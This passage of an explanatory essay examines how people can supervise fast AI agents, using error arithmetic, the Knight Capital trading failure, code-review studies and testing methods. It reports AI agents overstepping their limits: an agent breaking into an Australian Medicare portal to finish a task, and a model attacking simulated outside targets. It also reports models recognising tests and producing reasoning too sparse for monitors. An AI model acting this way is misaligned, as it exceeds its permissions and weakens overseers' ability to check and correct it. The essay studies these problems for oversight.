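Better reviewers would hardly help, because 19.8 errors a day would remain even if they recognised every error they saw. If the agent resolved 90 percent of its misreadings by asking, rather than half, only about four would remain. As agents speed up, preventing errors therefore becomes more important relative to checking a fixed number of decisions. To get back to 0.08 errors a day without more review or more questions, the agent would have to misread only about one decision in 12,400, rather than one in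 50.

But the owner has limited time to answer questions. In the earlier example, the manager asked 67 questions to raise 18 decisions that mattered. At that ratio, an agent would have to ask about 74 questions a day to resolve 20 misreadings. At five minutes each, answering them would take the owner over six hours. If she answered only 20 questions, about 34 errors a day would remain.

All these rates are hypothetical, although 60 percent is within the range that pairs of reviewers reached at Bosch. The calculation also treats errors as independent, but an AI agent's errors may well share a cause.

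### When every copy makes the same mistake

Suppose the agent has one wrong idea about what the owner wants, which spoils 1 percent of its 2,000 daily decisions. That makes 20 wrong decisions a day, about as many as before. Reviewers check 20 decisions at random and recognise the error 60 percent of the time, so the chance that they find it on a given day is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.6)²⁰ ≈ 11%

On average they find it after about nine days, when the agent has made about 176 wrong decisions. There is a 5 percent chance that the search takes more than about 25 days and that the agent makes more than about 500 wrong decisions in that time.

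Once people find a repeated misreading, one correction stops the error everywhere. If the 20 daily errors were unrelated, finding one would fix only that one, and the agent would make nearly 5,000 uncorrected errors in a working year of 250 days. The single repeated misreading causes 176 errors, provided the agent does not develop new misreadings. If it developed a new one every nine days, it would make about as many errors as if they were unrelated.

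The number of wrong decisions before discovery barely depends on how common the misreading is. It is roughly

N / (nd)

where n is the number of decisions reviewers check each day, which here gives 2,000 / (20 × 0.6) = 167. A misreading that spoils one decision in 1,000 takes about 84 days to find but does only two wrong things a day, so the total is about the same. The owner can reduce it only by slowing the agent, checking more decisions or recognising more of the errors.

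Repeated errors are worse than scattered ones if the reviewers have the same wrong idea. The calculation assumed that reviewers have a 60 percent chance of recognising the error each time they see it. But they may instead recognise this kind of error every time or never. If there is a 60 percent chance that they always recognise it, they have a 60 percent chance of finding the misreading after about 110 wrong decisions and a 40 percent chance of letting it continue all year, for a total of 5,000. The average is then over 2,000 wrong decisions a year instead of 176.

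They are also worse when the harm grows faster than the number of errors. A supplier who is paid late once will grumble, but if the agent misreads the payment terms for every supplier, they may all stop delivering in the same week and force the workshop to close. Correcting the agent changes only its future decisions. Rollback can undo some of the first 176 decisions, but not those that ended old relationships.

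When many firms use copies of the same agent, its mistakes do damage faster but are also discovered sooner. If 100 firms use the agent and each checks 20 decisions a day, the agent makes 2,000 wrong decisions on the first day, but at least one reviewer is almost certain to find one that day. If that firm tells the developer, a single update can correct all 100 copies. If each firm fixes its own copy without telling the developer, the copies will make about 17,600 wrong decisions in total. Telling the developer helps only with mistakes that every firm would object to.

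### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, showed in 2012 how much a fast system can do before anyone stops it. It settled the resulting case without admitting or denying the findings in the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), the main account of what went wrong. (The SEC is the US Securities and Exchange Commission.)

Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' share orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software happened to use the same signal that had once switched on the old code. The old code also no longer counted the shares it had already traded, so it would not stop when an order was filled.

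When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server. Over the next 45 minutes, SMARS made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, an average of nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

People had a chance to prevent this. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that named SMARS and described the error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff saw on a monitoring screen that a huge position was building up, but the screen did not show the account limits or stop any orders. The account where the unwanted shares first collected had a limit of $2 million. At the average rate that morning, an automatic stop at that limit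 would have taken effect within about a second.

Staff made the problem worse when they tried to fix it by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began running the old code too. A central change can correct every copy of an agent at once, but it can also spread a mistake to all of them just as fast. It may be safer to try a correction on one copy first, or to stop every copy while someone finds the cause.

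Knight's losses came from a software error, not a misunderstanding of anyone's wishes, so the case is weak evidence of how often AI agents cause such losses. But it shows that people watching a screen are a poor substitute for an automatic stop. Knight also had a warning the previous October, when it mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight had responded to earlier incidents too narrowly, preventing only the exact problem from recurring. An owner who tells her agent never to drop these two suppliers again would make the same mistake if the agent still treated price as her only concern.

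### The Medicare files

In other cases the agent acts quickly, but people take months to find out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of one such case, based largely on documents released to the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an experimental OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files.

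OpenAI had asked the agent to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the company expected its models to answer such questions from published statistics. The agent had trouble getting the figures, then got the server to run its commands. OpenAI found no evidence that it opened any patient's records. The agent was apparently still trying to answer the question, but it is unclear whether it misread the task's limits or recognised them and went ahead anyway.

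OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later. The team was reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs because of a July incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. Without that incident, the breach might have gone unnoticed for longer. Services Australia had not noticed it either. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also examine why government systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

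OpenAI then took another 29 days to tell the agency. It wrote on 10 September to an address meant for tips from the public, and staff first saw the e-mail a day and a half later, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI said in the e-mail that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords. But IT-Online reports that the company later listed credentials among the things the agent retrieved. So even someone who knows where to look may not find everything the first time. OpenAI apologised for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

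If the owner takes 54 days to notice a problem, a fast agent can do 100 times as much damage in that time as the office manager. The manager would make 1,080 decisions, while an agent making 2,000 a day would make 108,000. If 1 percent were wrong, the manager would have made about 11 mistakes and the agent 1,080.

### Are code reviewers keeping up?

The best evidence on whether people can keep up with agents comes from software development, where agents already do much of the work. Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, which others can review before anyone merges it into the main code.

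*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief had told engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, more than double the earlier 21.2. About 90 percent of these pull requests had the company's label for AI-written work.

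The quality measures changed little. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 percent, while the share that reversed an earlier change stayed about the same or fell slightly. Pull request authors were also no more likely to follow AI-written work with a bug fix than with a new feature. An optimistic reading is that review still works and that the agents' work is good enough to need less of it.

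The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle on average.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

If the shares and the totals start from about the same date, the number of pull requests with a written human comment still rose by about two thirds. People were doing more careful review than before, but the number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The company kept up largely by using AI reviewers in place of human ones.

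The steady rate of reversals is weak evidence that this was safe, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. If fewer people check the same code, they may find fewer problems. Reversals also reveal little about misunderstandings, since nobody would reverse the code that drops the owner's local suppliers until she found out about it. The study by He and colleagues concludes only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and notes that its measures miss many defects.

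Work that people did review carefully also took longer. Among pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 hours before the surge.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found stronger signs of a bottleneck. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub as successive AI tools appeared. Developers who used all the tools, including agents that work on their own, made 180 percent more commits (small recorded changes to code) and about 150 percent more pull requests, but only 30 percent more releases (finished versions that users can install).

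They explain the gap by human work at the later stages, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. In their model, the output of each stage depends on the code that arrives, X, and on human effort at that stage, H. Their estimates imply that extra code is a poor substitute for effort. If the two inputs have equal weight, output is

Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

With X and H both starting at 1, doubling the code raises output by only 21 percent, and an unlimited supply of code would raise it by 26 percent. Doubling both X and H would double output.

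The small rise in releases has other possible explanations. A team that publishes a new version every month may put more changes into each one. Some of the extra code may also not be worth releasing. That would fit another finding from Demirer and colleagues, that more new apps appeared on the four marketplaces they studied but total use of new apps did not rise.

The two readings are compatible, because an organisation whose agents write more than people can check must either let the work queue or review it less thoroughly. A queue limits the harm from misunderstandings by delaying all the work, good and bad. The company that He and colleagues studied mostly chose less thorough review. It got more code into use, but its people now know less about what that code does.

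Newer data also suggest that reviewers are giving less attention to each line. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public code of 224 organisations, most of them AI developers. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. But by June 2026, the number of review comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36 percent of its early-2024 level for AI-assisted work and 46 percent for the rest. The fall in both groups may mean that reviewers are overloaded in general, or that some AI use left no trace. Longer code would also lower the number of comments per line, even if reviewers were just as attentive.

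Studies disagree about how quickly projects accept AI-written work. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most pull requests written by a person and an AI together without explicit review. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), agents' pull requests merged faster than people's on average, but those from four of the five agents drew more comments. He and colleagues found that AI-written work took about 20 percent longer to get through human review than other work of similar size by the same author. Agents on public projects may receive easier tasks, and a fast merge can mean either that the work was good or that nobody looked closely.

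### Checking more or acting less

An owner who worries about this may ask her reviewers to check more decisions each day. This reduces the number of wrong decisions the agent makes before they discover a repeated misreading only if n × d rises. Suppose they check 40 decisions instead of 20 and spend half as long on each. If their detection rate, d, falls from 60 to 30 percent, n × d stays at 12 and nothing improves. If it falls to 20 percent, n × d is 8, and the agent makes about 250 wrong decisions before they find the error, up from 167.

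Some evidence suggests that attention does fall this way. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Many of those changes may have needed no comment. But the paid testers described earlier refused a dangerous command less often after many harmless requests, which suggests that some reviewers would also have missed real problems. An employer could measure how fast d falls among its own reviewers by planting known errors at different workloads.

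Slowing the agent works more reliably. If it made 200 decisions a day and reviewers still checked 20, they would still take about nine days to find a repeated misreading, but by then the misreading would have spoiled about 18 decisions instead of 176. However, the owner would lose nine tenths of the agent's work. An automatic stop loses much less work, because it takes effect only when the agent trades, spends or deletes far more than usual. It would have been a suitable safeguard for Knight, but it would not catch an agent that ends two suppliers' contracts in an ordinary week.

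The owner could instead let the agent work at full speed and delay only the decisions that she can't undo. For example, it could immediately draft letters ending contracts but hold them for 25 working days. In the example above, reviewers would have a 95 percent chance of finding the misreading before the first letter went out, and a single correction would save all the suppliers the misreading affected. A rarer misreading would need a longer hold, or someone to read every held letter, which is feasible if there are only a few letters. But waiting can also do harm, as when a good offer expires or the firm has to keep paying a supplier who delivers faulty parts.

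## Can AI agents be checked in ways that people cannot?

The speed of AI agents makes them hard to supervise, but people can check them in ways that they can't check an employee. Before the owner of the small firm starts using an AI agent, she can have it work through last year's 5,000 purchasing decisions. She can also have it make a decision again with one fact changed and no memory of the first time. She can't do either with a candidate for office manager.

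### Thousands of trials before the first real task

A developer can test a new model by having it redo an older model's work. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes past conversations between users and an older model, removes the older model's last reply, and has the new model write a replacement. Automated graders then count undesirable behavior, such as lying about the use of a tool.

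OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations in this way and compared its forecasts for 20 kinds of behavior with what happened after release. Half the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the true rate, though a few were much further off. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the method correctly predicted whether a rate would rise or fall 92 percent of the time. OpenAI registered its forecasts in advance for only one of the models, so the other results could somewhat overstate the method's accuracy.

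OpenAI later gave 54,218 past tasks from its own staff to two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra. An automated monitor looked for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the monitor flagged 73 of Sol's tasks and 34 of Astra's. An employer who watched Astra do 300 tasks would have had an 83 percent chance of seeing none of these actions, and could not have told which model was safer.

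Testing has limits even with this many trials. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The monitor also judges behavior by whether a reasonable user would mind it, and most users would not mind losing two small suppliers.

The owner could look for places where the agent misunderstands her wishes by having it make last year's decisions again and comparing its choices with her old manager's. If they differ in 150 of 5,000 cases, she needs to read only those 150. These would include any case where the agent dropped an old supplier that the manager had kept, but not cases where the manager had misunderstood her in the same way as the agent.

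### The same case with one detail changed

Rerunning a case with one detail changed can show what an agent's decision depends on. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did this with Astra before its release, using simulated cybersecurity exercises in which someone seemed to have left an internet connection on by accident. OpenAI reports that when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked outside targets, all simulated by other models, in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent). When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

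A clearer instruction therefore prevented nearly all these attacks, but the 60 attacks may not have been honest misunderstandings. Astra often reasoned about what it was allowed to do and then went beyond it, and it may sometimes have gone ahead because it suspected the targets were not real.

The owner could use the same method on her purchasing agent. She would give it 200 contract renewals, then the same 200 with the supplier's history changed from three years to thirty. If the decisions are the same, the agent gives little or no weight to long relationships. An agent may decide differently on two identical runs, so she should repeat each version a few times to learn how much its decisions vary by chance.

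She still has to think of changing the supplier's history. A program could instead vary every fact in the file and list the ones that affected the agent's decisions. If the list contains only price and freight, she may find it easier to notice that the supplier's history is missing than to think of it unprompted.

### Complete records and central updates

An agent's software can record every file the agent opens and every command it runs. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on code changes that each contained a bug people had later confirmed. The records show that the six strongest models opened the file with the bug in 95.6 percent of reviews, commented on that file in 80.2 percent, and identified the bug in 56.2 percent. When they missed the bug, they had usually opened the file that contained it. A human reviewer's written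 comments would not show this, because they leave out the files the reviewer read without commenting.

Complete records also let people investigate much later, as OpenAI did when it discovered the Medicare breach. But a record that the agent ended a contract doesn't show whether the owner minded.

Once the owner knows about a mistake, she can correct all copies of the agent at once. Developers do this on a larger scale when they replace a model. When Astra replaced Sol on the 54,218 tasks, serious flags became less common and the share of tasks with less serious flags fell from 19.5 to 13.6 percent, but flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more frequent. Yang and colleagues also found that a newer model could catch more bugs overall while missing some that the older one had caught, as many as 8.9 percent in one comparison. After each update, the owner should rerun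 the old tests as well as the one that prompted the correction.

### When a model recognises a test

Trials are useful only if the agent behaves the same way in real work. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), an Apollo Research study with OpenAI, examined training that discourages covert misbehavior. The results were hard to interpret because models increasingly recognized the tests. In one experimental training run, recognition rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Apollo's Hobbhahn reported that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it.

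Recognising a test can change how an agent behaves even if it is trying to help and has no reason to behave better when watched, because the test can reveal what the tester wants. If the owner invents a case in which a supplier of thirty years is about to lose a contract, the agent may guess that the long history is the point of the test and ask about it, though it might overlook the same fact in an ordinary week. The error can also go the other way, because an agent that thinks nothing is real may be more careless than it would be at work.

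Tests built from real work are harder to recognise. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real ones and tests, it labelled 5.4 percent of the real ones and 5.1 percent of the simulated ones as tests, but almost 100 percent of some traditional tests. The results for Astra were less reassuring, since its reasoning showed signs of recognising a test in 9.6 percent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. In tasks where neither model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol, so the recognition visible in their reasoning doesn't explain Astra's better record. But the models could also have recognised a test without writing about it.

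### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and people or other models can read it, whereas an employer cannot read a manager's thoughts. This may be the most direct check for misunderstandings. If an agent writes "she wants the lowest price, so the supplier's history doesn't matter", the owner can correct the agent before it ends a contract.

But the reasoning doesn't always include what she needs. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra's written reasoning is less dependable for monitoring than its predecessor's. It tends to be shorter, is sometimes nearly empty, and more often leaves out evidence a monitor would need. Astra broke safety and security rules less often than Sol in OpenAI's tests, but if its behavior did get worse, a monitor would have a harder time noticing.

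A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. A model that assumes only price matters may never write that down, just as the office manager never said it aloud. OpenAI found that monitors generally did better when they could see a model's actions as well as its reasoning. If the owner asked for a written plan before the work started, they would depend less on what the agent happens to write along the way.

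### Second opinions on work that the client can't judge

Most people can't check an expert's work. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni introduced the term "credence good" for a service whose buyer can't judge, even afterwards, whether it was what he needed. Dentistry and car repairs are common examples. A patient whose tooth stops hurting after a filling doesn't know whether it would have stopped anyway. In a field experiment published in 2020, Gottschalk, Mimra and Waibel sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 dentists, and more than a quarter of them recommended treatment. The experiment could not fully separate dentists who were mistaken from those who wanted the income.

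A client can compare one expert's judgment with a second expert's. Van Such and colleagues (2017) studied 286 patients whom other clinicians had referred to the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group. The final diagnosis was clearly different from the original in 21 percent of cases, the same in 12 percent, and more precise in most of the others. These patients probably had unusually puzzling illnesses, so the figures don't apply to ordinary visits. A second doctor would still have to ask a patient like Susan what she wanted.

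As with two auditors, a second opinion adds little if both experts miss the same errors. If two reviewers each miss 40 percent of errors independently, both miss 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If they miss exactly the same ones, both miss 40 percent. In general, with a miss rate of m, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. With ρ at 0.5, the two reviewers would both miss 28 percent.

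### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Using models from different companies may not give an owner independent second opinions, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined two large sets of multiple-choice answers. In one set, 71 models answered questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. In the other set, which had 349 models and questions that mostly had more options, the figure was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

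These percentages can't be used as ρ, because they are not the chance that both models are wrong. Kim and colleagues also had one model grade another's answers. The grading model overrated models less accurate than itself, because it counted shared mistakes as correct. Models from the same company tended to be more alike, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. Second opinions may therefore become less independent as models improve.

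Voting among many models doesn't solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

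A reviewer who finds a bug can show it to the others, so reviewers don't have to vote. Yang and colleagues combined reviews from Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which separately found about 58, 56 and 57 percent of the bugs. If their misses had been independent, the three together would have found 92 percent. The combined review found about 60 percent. The agent that merged the reviews may have caused some of the shortfall by discarding correct findings. But three reviews by Sol alone did slightly better, at 61 percent, so using different models brought no visible benefit.

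### How good are AI code reviewers?

Estimates of their detection rate vary widely, partly because researchers tested different models and counted different things as errors. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) and *SWE-PRBench* (2026) counted problems that human reviewers had raised, while Yang and colleagues and *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) counted known bugs.

| Study | What the AI reviewer had to find | Share found by the best |
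|---|---|---|
| *SWE-PRBench* | Problems that human reviewers raised | 31% |
| Pereira and colleagues | One known bug per change | About 33% |
| *Code Review Agent Benchmark* | Problems that human reviewers raised | About 40% |
| Yang and colleagues | One known bug per change | 72% |

The last figure is for Claude Opus 5, a much newer model than those in the study by Pereira and colleagues. Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 48 percent of the same bugs. Opus 5 found 80 percent of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64 percent of those they had missed, so it is a useful addition to human review. Performance fell by up to 25.5 percent on one company's private code, where more of the bugs were not visible in the change itself and required knowledge of the project to find.

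None of these studies measured how often an AI reviewer objects to code that has nothing wrong with it. The nearest measure is the share of its comments that are useful. Pereira and colleagues report a share of 78 percent for Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google. But it found only 8 percent of the known bugs, so a client who judged it by its comments would have thought it much better than it was.

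Asking for more findings can also produce more false alarms. An earlier study, *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), found that reviewers told to find every hidden problem raised many spurious ones. Opus 5 listed about six findings per change, and Yang and colleagues did not check whether the findings unrelated to the known bug were correct. They also cite an experiment in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

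### Technical faults and mistaken goals

AI reviewers also tend to believe the stated purpose of a code change. In one case Yang and colleagues describe, the author's description and a comment in the code both made a false claim about what the code did. Every model they tested accepted the claim and approved the faulty code. If AI reviewers can miss a contradiction between code and its stated purpose, they are unlikely to question a stated purpose that the code does follow.

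The checks therefore differ in what they can tell the owner.

| Check | Finds technical faults | Reveals that the agent has misread her wishes |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning past decisions | Yes | Yes, if someone who knows her wishes judges the results |
| Changing one detail | Yes | Yes, if the detail matters to her |
| Searching complete records | Yes | Mostly after she knows what to look for |
| Reading the agent's reasoning | Sometimes | Yes, if the agent writes down what it thinks she wants |
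| AI review of finished work | Often | Rarely, if the reviewer has only the agent's instructions |

For a second opinion on what she wants, the owner probably needs a reviewer with different information more than a different model. Two models given only the instruction "cut what we pay suppliers" are likely to make the same assumptions about what else she wants. A second copy of the same model could do better if it first read thirty years of her letters to the suppliers, or interviewed her, and then listed what she might object to before seeing the agent's plan. The measurements of shared mistakes come from legal questions, examinations and software bugs, so they don't show how much this would help. The owner could find out by testing both kinds of reviewer, as she would test an auditor, on decisions she has already judged.
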